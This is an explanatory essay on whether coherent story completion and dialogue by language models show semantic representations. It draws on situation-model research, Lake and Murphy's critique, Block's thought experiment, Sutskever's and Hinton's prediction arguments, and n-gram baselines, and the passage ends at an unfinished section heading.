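# Fluent text and language understanding: what story completion and dialogue show about a model's semantic representations

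## What do "fluent generation" and "semantic representation" mean?

Language models are neural networks that learn, from very large collections of text, to assign probabilities to whatever piece of text comes next. By choosing one piece after another, a model can finish a story, answer a letter or hold a conversation. Psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this ability reveals. When a person tells a coherent story about a lost key, listeners assume that the teller has some grasp of where the key is. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, are among those who resist assuming the same of a model, because they think current models rely too heavily on patterns in text.

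Fluent generation is the production of text that is grammatical, coherent and suited to its context. The term describes only the text, not how it was produced. Someone who has thought a story through can generate fluently, and so might a system that only does pattern continuation, which means writing what usually follows similar text. A semantic representation is an internal state of a system that encodes what a text says is the case, independently of its wording, and affects what the system does next. One can doubt that fluent text is good evidence of such a state without believing that models have none, though it is easy to slip from the first view to the second.

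### How a language model writes

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "Key" is likely to be a single token, while a rare surname may take several. The model takes the tokens so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of the token at position t, given all the tokens before it, is written p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). Multiplying these probabilities for all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

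Training improves the network's predictions. The network receives real text and predicts the next token, and a training program compares the prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the network's connection weights to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, trace the approach to a small network that Jeffrey Elman trained around 1990 on sentences as simple as "dog chases cat". Today's models differ from Elman's in size, training data and their use of attention, which draws weighted information from earlier tokens.

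Suppose a model is completing a story in which Mara puts a key in a blue box, later moves the key to a drawer, and then gives the box to Tom. Tom opens the box, and the model has to write what he finds. It might assign a probability of 0.5 to "a", 0.3 to "nothing", and the rest to other tokens (these figures are invented). Sampling means drawing one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, though software can also sharpen the distribution first or always take the most probable token. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) describes how each new token then joins the text from which the model generates the next one. If the first token drawn is "a", the next may well be "key". The same model can therefore write "a key" on one run and "nothing" on another, so a single continuation shows only a small part of what the model computes.

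The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. Anything earlier has no influence on the next token. McClelland and colleagues counted this among the limits of the models of 2020, which had no memory for situations outside a fixed span. Windows have since grown from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands or more, enough for a long novel. The story about Mara takes up only a few dozen tokens, so the size of the window can't explain why a model gets the ending wrong.

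A network trained only to predict text is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. After "List three fruit" it may well continue with "List three vegetables", as a school worksheet would. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Post-training*, point out that there is a limit to what we can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. Developers therefore train it further. Course slides by SFUNatLangLab (2026) give the usual order. Instruction tuning comes first, using examples that pair an instruction ("List three fruit") with a response ("Apple, orange, banana"). Preference optimization follows, using reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different texts. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in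 chatbots.

Results from base models and instruction-tuned models are not interchangeable. A base model may give a wrong answer about Tom's box because wrong answers are common in the kind of text it is continuing, such as a multiple-choice quiz. A chatbot's helpful tone comes partly from training on which replies people preferred.

### The text and the situation

Psychologists who study reading also distinguish a text from the situation it describes. According to *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998), many if not most cognitive psychologists thought until the early 1980s that understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. Two 1983 books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, shifted attention to the situation. Zwaan and Radvansky define situation models as "integrated mental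 representations of a described state of affairs". The model represents who and what is in the scene, where they are and how they are related, and the reader updates it clause by clause.

After the first sentence of the story about Mara, the model would contain a woman and a box with a key in it. The second sentence moves the key to the drawer, which empties the box if it held only the key, although no sentence mentions an empty box. The third puts the box in Tom's hands. When he opens it, "nothing" fits the situation. The wording alone would suggest "a key", because a key and a box have each come up twice and boxes that people open in stories tend to have something in them.

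Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish a situation model from a schema, which is a mental representation of a stereotyped situation. A person's knowledge of how restaurant visits generally go is a schema, while remembering one particular lunch at Chez Pierre takes a situation model. The distinction also applies to machines, since a system trained on thousands of stories about boxes could have an excellent schema for opening boxes but no record of the particular box in a given story.

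McClelland and colleagues use a similar passage. John puts beer in a cooler, and someone takes it out while he is playing volleyball. When he comes back thirsty and opens the cooler, a reader expects him to find the beer gone. If the person took the ice instead, the reader expects warm beer. Changing that one word changes the ending, however much text comes between them. Similarly, if the sentence about the drawer is deleted from the story about Mara, the right ending becomes "a key". A system that keeps track of the situation should get both versions right, whereas answering "nothing" in the original version alone could be luck or a tendency, learned from mystery stories, to say that boxes are empty.

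Kintsch's account of reading also includes a level between the wording and the situation, which he called the textbase. It holds the propositions that the text expresses, without the exact wording, such as that Mara moved the key and that she moved it to a drawer. A textbase is a thin semantic representation, but it can lack the consequence that the key is no longer in the box. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate this in *Comprehension* with a passage about the valves of the heart. A reader with a correct textbase might recite the passage by rote, and even report that it was about valves, yet be unable to work out how the heart functions. Psychologists were therefore describing people who reproduce a text without understanding it long before any computer could do so convincingly.

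### What readers remember

The best-known experiment is by Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Later they often claimed to have heard that the fish swam beneath "it", the log. Participants who had heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made the corresponding mistake. Both mistakes replace "them" with "it", but participants mostly made the one that left the described situation unchanged. A fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, but a fish beneath turtles next to a log need not be.

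This result is less secure than its fame suggests. A public atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work of Bransford and colleagues, by Rachev (2025), who ran it in Bulgarian and found no significant effect of the expected kind. The atlas classes that outcome as uninformative, so it hardly refutes the original, but the case for situation models needs evidence beyond this one experiment.

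*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analyses an experiment by Susan Zimny that separately measured memory for a text's wording, for what it stated (the textbase) and for the situation it described. Participants read texts of 150 to 200 words about routine events, such as a trip to the movies, and then judged whether they had seen certain sentences before. One group took the test immediately, and others after 40 minutes, two days or four days. Some test sentences came straight from the text, some were paraphrases, some were inferences that a reader could reliably draw, and some were new but fitting. If participants accepted original sentences more often than paraphrases, they must have remembered the wording. If they accepted paraphrases more often than inferences, they remembered what the text stated, and if they accepted inferences more often than new sentences, they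 remembered the situation. Memory for wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for the textbase faded but was still there after four days, and memory for the situation stayed high throughout.

The researchers chose routine events so that they could predict which situation model a reader would build, but readers could also use their general knowledge of how people go to the movies. The new but fitting sentences only partly control for this. Kintsch and colleagues also note that forgetting rates depend on the material and the task, and that in other settings people remember wording for a long time.

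Fletcher and Chrysler (1990) used stories that relied less on familiar routines. Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, describe one in which a man called George shows off five art treasures of different prices. Readers later saw a sentence from the story with its last word missing and chose between two endings. In the full sentence, George's wife learns that the necklace cost more than the carpet. Choosing "carpet" over "rug" requires memory for the exact word. Choosing it over "painting" requires memory for the proposition, because the necklace also cost more than the painting and the sentence would still be true. "Vase" would make the sentence false in the story. Readers chose correctly more often than chance when the wrong word was a synonym, more often still when it changed the proposition, and most often when it changed the facts.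 A reader has to get the order of prices largely from the story, so these results are harder to explain by general knowledge.

### A weak sense and a strong one

"Semantic representation" has weaker and stronger senses. In the weak sense, it is a record of the situation a text describes, for example that the key is in the drawer, the box is empty, and Tom has the box. The record must affect the system's output, but the system need not know what a key looks like. A simple program that kept a table of objects and their locations, and updated it correctly from each sentence, would qualify.

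It would not qualify in the strong sense, which also ties the record to perception, action and concepts. In Lake and Murphy's view, human word meaning ordinarily has these ties. A word activates a concept, which connects to the world through perceptual and motor mechanisms. Someone who hears "Watch out for the car" can pick out the car, knows why it is dangerous and jumps back onto the sidewalk. Lake and Murphy hold that word representations should let a speaker describe a scene in view, choose words to suit a goal, follow instructions, make sense of new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change beliefs on hearing something new. For Tom's key, the strong sense would include recognising a key in a drawer full of cutlery and knowing what Tom could do with it.

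Human situation models may well be strong in this sense. The review chapter *Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* concludes that readers routinely use perceptual and motor representations to understand what a narrative describes. The two senses still need separate evidence, because a model that has never seen a key might track one through a story without error, while a robot that handles keys well might fail to do so. Later sections therefore state which sense applies.

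### How complete is a human reader's record?

People do not always build representations as careful as these experiments might suggest. In 2002 Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed that comprehension is usually only "good enough" for the task at hand, which in conversation is mostly to produce a suitable reply. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) collects the evidence. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Most also see nothing odd in a question about where to bury the survivors of a disaster.

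People also misunderstand plain sentences. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people agree that Mary bathed the baby, although grammatically she bathed herself. When college students heard "the dog was bitten by the man" and were asked who did the biting, a large proportion got it wrong. They had no such difficulty with "it was the man who bit the dog", even though that construction is rarer. Ferreira and Patson infer that listeners take the first noun phrase as the one who acts, and that this shortcut sometimes overrides a full analysis of the grammar.

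It is unclear how far this goes. In *Good enough processing*, Frances (2024) reviewed 531 works that cite the 2002 proposal, found 21 that tested it directly on healthy adults, and judged their evidence mixed. In a 2008 study, people read ambiguous sentences faster than unambiguous ones, as if they had not bothered to resolve the ambiguity. Other researchers later fitted computational models to the same data and concluded that such unresolved readings were rare, if they occurred at all.

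Readers are especially weak at tracking places, which matters for a story about a key and a box. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track spatial information spontaneously, though they can do it when asked. Someone hurrying through the story about Mara might well expect Tom to find a key, and notice the mistake on a second look. A fair comparison would put the same question to people and models under similar conditions. It also wouldn't treat one slip as proof that the knowledge is missing, since most people who answer "two" could say who built the ark.

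## Why would a coherent story not show that the model represents what the story says?

Lake and Murphy tested models no larger than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Before they finished the paper, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and was trained on about 25 times as much text. On social media, people began to post long conversations with GPT-3 and stories it had completed. Some people who discussed the work with Lake and Murphy granted that GPT-3 had no contact with the world its words describe, but thought it "simply too good not to be 'real' in some way". Lake and Murphy expanded the paper to answer this view.

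They agree that GPT-3 performs impressively in story completion and conversation, where a person types some text and the model responds with more text. They suggest that it does well because its greater computing power let it take in much more context as it learned. A coherent story could come about in two ways. The model might form a semantic representation of the beginning and build a continuation that makes sense in that situation. Or it might supply "the kinds of sentences that follow that kind of beginning" in its training text. One would expect a coherent story either way, so the coherence doesn't show which of them happened.

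In the story about Mara's key, a model that only continued patterns would write a grammatical, well-paced sentence about Tom's discovery even if it got the contents of the box wrong. A reader who had lost track of the key might not notice the mistake.

Lake and Murphy offer some evidence that this is more than a possibility. GPT-3 scored poorly on reading comprehension tests compared with models tuned for those tests. If a model continues passages well but can't answer questions about them, its continuations don't seem to depend on whatever the questions measure. Lake and Murphy conclude only that the model may write something that fits a passage without completely "understanding" it. Newer models score far better, but the argument about stories doesn't depend on those scores, only on whether pattern continuation can produce coherent text.

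They add that some people can carry on a reasonable conversation about a subject and later turn out to have almost no understanding of it. A dinner guest who has read two reviews of a novel can discuss its bleak ending without knowing which of the sisters dies. But the guest still understands English, follows the other guests' remarks and knows what a sister is. No human example will show whether anything could converse well with no semantic representations at all.

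### The four-horned unicorns

An earlier part of the paper examines a passage that GPT-2 wrote. OpenAI's researchers gave the model an opening in which scientists in a remote Andean valley discover a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued for several paragraphs in the style of a news report. In its first sentence, the scientist names the population after "their distinctive horn", but the next sentence describes "these four-horned, silver-white unicorns".

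GPT-2's training data probably contained no opening like this, and Lake and Murphy credit the model with continuing it fluently. They still find two mistakes. The story gives unicorns four horns, when it is general knowledge that they have one, and it contradicts itself by giving them one horn in one sentence and four in the next. The contradiction matters more here, since an author may give unicorns any number of horns as long as the number stays the same. Pattern continuation would easily explain it, because "distinctive horn" suits a unicorn, "four-horned, silver-white" suits a newly discovered animal, and each phrase fits the words around it. A reader would notice the contradiction only by keeping track of the number of horns.

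One contradiction in one passage is weak evidence by itself that a model doesn't represent what it describes. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the second, and nobody doubts that he had some representation of Watson. The comparison is imperfect, because Doyle wrote the two novels a couple of years apart, while GPT-2 contradicted itself after one sentence.

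GPT-3 made similar mistakes. A news article it wrote about the United Methodist Church calls a new split the second in the church's history and dates the first to 1968, but then mentions another in 2016, which would make the new split the third. Lake and Murphy allow that the 2016 split might be an intellectual one rather than a formal one. Yet human judges found this article the most human-like of GPT-3's samples. Lake and Murphy also point out that readers fill gaps in a model's output from their own knowledge. A story may therefore seem coherent in large part because of what the reader adds.

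Lake and Murphy also checked whether GPT-2 gives the same answer when the wording changes, as a system with a semantic representation should. They had it complete "A squirrel is a" and "Squirrels are", and compared the probabilities it gave to mammals, birds, fish and insects. Over 31 animals, GPT-2 chose the right class for 84% of the singular sentences and 77% of the plural ones, but the two answers disagreed for more than a third of the animals. This tests what the model learned in training and stored in its weights. A record of a particular story would have to be in the network's temporary activity while it processes that story, so a model could be inconsistent about squirrels in general and still keep track of the one in the story. Lake and Murphy doubted that anyone could correct GPT-2 by telling it that unicorns have one horn, because a single sentence would barely change what it had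 learned. But within one story, the model could use that sentence without any change to its weights, as long as the sentence is still in the context window.

### How much is one good ending worth?

Lake and Murphy's argument becomes more exact as a question about evidence. Call R the hypothesis that the model represents the situation and uses that representation to write the ending, and C the hypothesis that it writes the ending by pattern continuation. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, determines how far an ending E should shift the odds between them:

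odds after E = odds before E × P(E | R) / P(E | C)

P(E | R) is the probability of such an ending if R is true, and P(E | C) is its probability if C is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A result that R makes very probable is still poor evidence for R if C makes it almost as probable.

Suppose the two hypotheses, that the model represents the situation and that it only continues patterns well, are equally likely at the start. As invented figures, say the first kind of model ends the story coherently 90% of the time and the second kind 80%. One coherent ending then raises the odds that the model represents the situation from even to 1.125 to 1 (0.9 / 0.8), which raises the probability from 50% to about 53%.

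Some endings have to agree with a fact that changed during the story, such as what is in Tom's box. A model that represents the situation still gets such an ending right 90% of the time. Pattern continuation might produce the right ending only 30% of the time, because the familiar scene has something in the box. A right ending therefore gives odds of 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 to 1, and the probability of R is 75%. Ten independent right endings multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, which gives 59,049 to 1. It would take 94 independent endings that are merely coherent to provide as much evidence.

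Wrong endings are also evidence. Each has a probability of 0.1 under R and 0.7 under C, so it divides the odds of R over C by seven. After two right endings and one wrong one, the odds are 9 to 7.

The starting odds explain why the same story can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. A listener might begin at 99 to 1 that an adult who tells a story about a lost key has some grasp of where the key is. A coherent ending raises those odds to about 111 to 1. Nearly all of the listener's confidence came from long experience with people before the story began. Lake and Murphy make much the same point without using odds. They argue that people give human speakers the benefit of the doubt because humans can generally use language to deal with the world, and that there is not yet reason to do the same for a model that has only text.

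### When ten endings count as one

The figure of 59,049 to 1 comes from multiplying the ratios, which is valid only if the endings are independent: under each hypothesis, getting one right must not make the next more likely to be right. Ten stories built on the same plan don't meet this condition. If someone opens an emptied container in every story, a model that habitually writes "nothing" at that point gets all ten right, and a model with the opposite habit gets all ten wrong.

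Suppose a pattern-continuer has a 0.3 chance of having the lucky habit. Its chance of getting ten endings right is 0.3, rather than 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. A model that represents each situation and makes independent errors has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The ratio of these chances is only about 1.16 to 1, so the ten successes are hardly stronger evidence than one coherent story. Mixing in stories where the key stays in the box would expose the habit.

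Selecting examples weakens the evidence in a similar way, and GPT-3's reputation came partly from examples that people had chosen to post. Someone who generates ten endings and shows only the best will have a correct one to show 97% of the time, even if each has only a 0.3 chance of being correct. A model that represents the situation would also almost always produce at least one correct ending, so the ratio of the two probabilities falls to about 1.03.

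The least certain number in the calculation is the 0.3. Nobody can look up how often pattern continuation would get Tom's box right, because that depends on the training text and on how well the network generalises from it. If the test story was in the training text, the figure may be close to 1. The figure also rises as networks grow, since a bigger network with more text continues patterns better, so the same coherence from a pattern-continuer is much less surprising now than it would have been in 2010. It may also be that neither hypothesis is quite right. A model might keep a record of where people are but guess what is in their boxes, and then one would have to work out the odds separately for each kind of fact.

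### A machine made of stored replies

The dinner guest at least understands English. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses well without understanding the language. Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The definition is based on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

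People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one of these in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and it continues this way for the hour. It talks as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand.

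He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He excludes only certain processes, such as retrieving stored replies, and would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology were quite unlike ours.

The machine would also get Tom's box right, because the programmers kept track of the key when they wrote the replies. So even a long run of endings that depend on tracked facts doesn't logically prove that the system producing them has a record of the situation.

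Nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is surely too few, and takes 30 turns in the hour. The table must then cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block acknowledges that he relies heavily on "in principle", but his argument needs no more than that, because a definition of intelligence fails if even an unbuildable machine satisfies it without being intelligent. His argument doesn't make the table a serious hypothesis about a language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens of training text, enough for only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. If such a network replies sensibly to things that nobody has typed before, it must have compressed what it learned into a form that applies to new cases.

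That doesn't show what information the network has kept. It could continue stories about boxes by tracking what each box contains. It could also use the rule that a box usually has something in it when a character opens it, which works for most stories and requires no record of any particular box. Both methods are compact, so a system can be far more compact than Block's table and still represent much less than a reader's situation model does.

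### The case that prediction requires understanding

Those who think that models do understand also start from compression. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it built the early GPT models, makes the case with a detective novel. He gave one version to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*. On the novel's last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. A system that is "really, really good" at prediction will have a good guess, perhaps narrowing the field to two or three people. Sutskever thinks it couldn't do this without "really going deep into the meaning of the novel". He called the argument intuitive and conceded that understanding is a "nebulous" concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts.

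Sutskever repeated the example to Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript in Alan Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that a network that compresses the statistics of text very well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and that the text is itself "a projection of the world". NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes a shorter version. Around the same time, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He argued that to compress the statistics of what people write, a system has to work out what causes them, including people's thoughts and feelings.

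He also had evidence from an experiment. Before the GPT models, OpenAI researchers trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and a single unit inside it came to indicate whether a review was favourable.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, attaches fewer conditions to the claim that language models understand. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a network of this kind acquires a lot of linguistic knowledge that "wasn't put in by people". In 2023 he told CBS News that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences" (*"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*). In 2025 R&D World reported his talk at the Ai4 conference, where he called language models "the best model we have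 of how people understand language". He said "it's not just autocomplete" because the models predict from features of the words in the context.

Geoffrey Hinton typed a riddle into GPT-4 for CBS News. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, since repainting those would waste resources. This is better evidence than a fluent paragraph that the model represents what the text says, because the right answer depends on facts in the riddle. But it is only one answer, and a second riddle in which yellow paint faded to blue would have been a useful check.

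### What does the detective novel prove?

Sutskever's claim is about systems that predict well enough, and real systems predict imperfectly. In training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the culprit's name is one token. A network that can't choose between eight suspects gives the name a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of 3 bits. A network that has identified the culprit and gives the name a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.15 bits. The difference is 2.85 bits, and it occurs once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 words. Averaged over the book, that is less than 0.00003 bits per word, while the penalty for a typical word is several bits. A network could therefore predict detective novels extremely well on average without being able to identify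 the murderer.

A network could also save those bits without following the clues. If culprits tend to be characters whom the reader met early and never suspected, a network that has learned this convention might narrow eight suspects to three. That would save about half of the bits, and Sutskever would count it as a good guess. His phrase "the process that produced the text" allows for this, because that process includes the habits of mystery writers as well as the events they describe. If the novel is famous, reviews and summaries in the training text may also name the culprit.

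Still, training does reward keeping track of a scene. Few words in a novel depend on the murderer's identity, but many depend on who is in the room, who is speaking and what somebody is holding. A network with a record of the scene could predict these words slightly better on page after page. This is a good reason to expect training to favour some representation of the scene, probably more for ordinary facts like these than for brilliant deductions. OpenAI's experiment with reviews suggests that training can produce representations, though an indicator of whether a customer was pleased is much simpler than a record of who has the box.

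Hinton's shorter version has the same gap. He told CBS News that predicting the next word "really accurately" takes real intelligence, but a phone's keyboard software predicts it poorly without understanding anything, so his argument depends on how accurate is accurate enough. Greenberg suggested a way around this problem, which is that prediction "sort of operationalizes understanding", and Sutskever agreed. But if understanding just means predicting text well, then good predictors understand by definition, and the claim no longer bears on whether they contain a record of the situation.

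Even a network that has learned to track scenes may sometimes fail to do so, much as people slip on the question about Moses and the ark. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever says that networks already have many abilities that are "not quite very reliable". In *Ilya Sutskever*, his return to Patel's podcast in late 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He wasn't talking about stories in particular, but if he is right, a model's success with ordinary stories is weaker evidence that it can handle an odd one than the same success would be in a person.

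### "Not shown" is not "not there"

These points do not show that models lack semantic representations. In the calculation above, a coherent ending raised the odds of representation from 1 to 1 to 1.125 to 1, so it is weak evidence for representation. Lowering the odds would take an observation that is more likely if the model is only continuing patterns than if it represents the story, such as a wrong ending. Similarly, a history exam with no chemistry questions doesn't show whether a candidate knows chemistry.

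Lake and Murphy mostly respect this difference. They write that a coherent story "does not mean" that the model has formed a semantic representation, without claiming that it has not. They note that theorists have a mixed record of predicting what a kind of computer model can never do, and they make no such prediction themselves. They do argue that text-only models can learn that "knife" and "knives" appear in the same kinds of passages, but "don't know that there are things". This claim concerns semantic representation in the strong sense, and it rests on the models' lack of contact with the world rather than on anything about stories. Someone could accept it and still think that GPT-3 kept a record, in the weak sense, of where Mara put the key.

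In May 2026 Hinton told an audience in New York that AI companies are creating new "beings", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that the companies are making "interactive fiction", which they train to predict how actual beings use language (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). Whether a model is a being, or experiences anything, is a much larger question than whether it can keep track of a key in a story, but Marcus's description could mislead someone about the smaller question too. It correctly describes what developers train a model to do, and that doesn't settle what the network acquires in learning to do it.

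## How much coherence can come from continuing patterns in training text?

The simplest system that continues patterns does nothing but count. An n-gram model is a table of how often each sequence of n tokens occurs in the training text. To choose the next token, the program takes the last n − 1 tokens and looks up what followed them:

P(next token | last n − 1 tokens) = count(last n − 1 tokens followed by the next token) / count(last n − 1 tokens)

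Nothing in the table could record the content of a particular story, so any coherence in the output comes from continuing patterns alone. This makes these models a useful baseline.

Take the beginning "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent ...", which most people would finish with "Greek". Suppose that each word and each full stop is one token, and that the training text contains these sequences (the counts are invented):

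| Tokens the model uses | Occurrences | Followed by "English" | Followed by "Greek" |
|---|---|---|---|
| speak fluent | 20,000 | 9,000 | 200 |
| . I speak fluent | 2,000 | 900 | 20 |
| Athens. I speak fluent | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| in Athens. I speak fluent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 3-gram model uses only "speak fluent", so it gives "English" a probability of 45% and "Greek" 1%. A 5-gram model uses four tokens and does no better, because "Athens" is the fifth token back. A 6-gram model includes "Athens" and gives "Greek" 75%, based on three of four occurrences. A 7-gram model can't assign a probability, because its six tokens never occur together in the training text and the formula divides zero by zero. The usual remedy is backoff, dropping the earliest token repeatedly until the counts are usable.

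So a counting model can produce "Greek" although nothing in it connects Athens with Greece. It does so because three people happened to write the same five tokens. It would probably fail on "I grew up in Athens but now live in Leeds. I speak fluent". It would also fail on the original sentence with Thessaloniki in place of Athens if nobody had written that version, because in a table of counts "Athens" is no closer to "Thessaloniki" than to "Tuesday". More text helps only slowly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different sequences of five tokens, and a trillion tokens of training text can contain at most a trillion of them.

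Text from a small n-gram model also drifts. A 3-gram model might write, "I speak fluent English at home and away games are played on Saturday morning the train was late." Every run of three words in it is ordinary English, but the model chooses "away" using only "home and", so the earlier words about speaking English have no effect on the choice. The story about Mara's key would go wrong in the same way. By the time Tom opens the box, the sentence about the drawer is far outside the two-word context, and a context long enough to include it would almost certainly match nothing in the training text.

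### Counting five trillion tokens

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the fixed limit on n. Their program starts with the whole text so far and drops tokens from the front until the rest occurs at least once in the training text. It then predicts from what followed those occurrences. In the Athens example, it would stop at "Athens. I speak fluent" and predict "Greek".

A table of all long sequences would be too large to store, since even the 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead used a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average for a phrase of any length. The researchers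 indexed five trillion tokens in total, making theirs the largest n-gram model anyone had built.

To test the unlimited model's predictions, the researchers used a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. On human-written text, the unlimited model was correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, it was correct more than 75% of the time.

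These figures are high for a system that represents nothing about the text in front of it, but they are less surprising given which tokens it gets right. Liu and colleagues found it good at finishing long words that span several tokens (such as "hippopotamus"), common phrases (such as "born in"), and names that have already begun ("educated at Tr" continues with "inity College"). It was poor at the first token of a name, which requires supplying the fact itself. The preceding few words nearly determine much of any text, so a system can correctly predict a large part of a story without following it.

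Liu and colleagues also mixed the counting model's probabilities with those of neural networks. The mixture predicted text better than the network alone, though within each family of models larger networks gained less. In preliminary experiments, the mixture did not seem to help with open-ended writing and could make it worse, because the counting model sometimes proposed a completely irrelevant token and the text then went off topic. A rare bad prediction barely changes an average over thousands of tokens, but in a story all the later text has to continue from it. Counting at this scale produces phrases and plausible parts of sentences, but these experiments don't show that it can produce a story.

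### How much of a network's behaviour do counts describe?

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that use attention. Their text doesn't drift after a few words, so they must do something that a small table of counts can't, though it could still be fairly similar. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) shows that simple n-gram rules often approximate a transformer's predictions well on Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a collection of very simple short stories.

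Agreement between a network and n-gram rules is weaker support for the counting view than it seems. A network that kept a perfect record of every scene would also finish "once upon a" with "time". Nearby words determine so many tokens that any good predictor will agree with n-gram rules much of the time, whatever else it computes. The informative tokens are those on which the network and the rules disagree, especially those that depend on a fact in the story.

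The paper treats it as clear that leading models go well beyond such rules. For example, no list of word sequences would satisfy a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. The paper then speculates that a similar account might still work if the statistics were over categories of words instead of single tokens. Words belong to the same category if they occur in similar contexts, as "Athens", "Thessaloniki" and "Patras" do. One rule could then be to continue with "Greek" after "I grew up in", a Greek city, and "I speak fluent". This rule would work even for cities that had never appeared in that sentence, and it would still be a rule about what usually follows what. Nobody has shown that leading models work this way. But the proposal matters to the argument about stories, because a model that continued patterns using good categories would write far more coherently than infini-gram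 does.

### How much generated text repeats old text?

If models mainly reused stored passages, their output should overlap heavily with their training text. Liu and colleagues tested this with their index. They gave seven networks, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of various documents and let them write the rest. For each generated token, they measured the longest run of text just before it that also appeared in the indexed text, and checked whether the counting model would have predicted that token.

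Overall, the counting model predicted the networks' text about as well as it predicted human text. When the software always took the most probable token, the 70-billion-parameter network's text shared longer runs with the index than human text did, but when it drew at random from the more probable tokens, the overlap was similar to that of human text. Larger networks overlapped slightly more, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that they memorise more and are more likely to copy. The measurement probably misses some copying, because the index was not the training text of the largest networks. Two families of models trained on the indexed text did agree with it more.

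Overlap is hard to interpret without comparable figures for human writing. At half or more of the positions in the human documents, at least the last six tokens had already appeared in the same order somewhere in the 360 billion tokens. People constantly reuse phrases that others have written, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand their own sentences. A shared run of six tokens is therefore almost no evidence of copying, though a run of sixty would be strong evidence.

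Novel wording is equally poor evidence of a semantic representation. A table of three-word sequences can produce the drifting sentence about away games and the late train, even though that sentence has probably never appeared anywhere before. A random string of tokens would score highest on a measure of novelty alone.

An old plot can also reappear in new words. Suppose a model writes that Priya puts a coin in a red tin, moves the coin under a plate and hands the tin to Sam, who finds it empty. This is the same story as the one about Mara, but a search for matching text would miss it because the two share no long sequence of words. A test of originality would have to compare events rather than wording. Even that test would not show whether the model represents the situation it describes, since a novelist can reuse a plot and still know where every character is, and a system could combine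 stock events into a new plot while losing track of its characters.

### What is a stochastic parrot?

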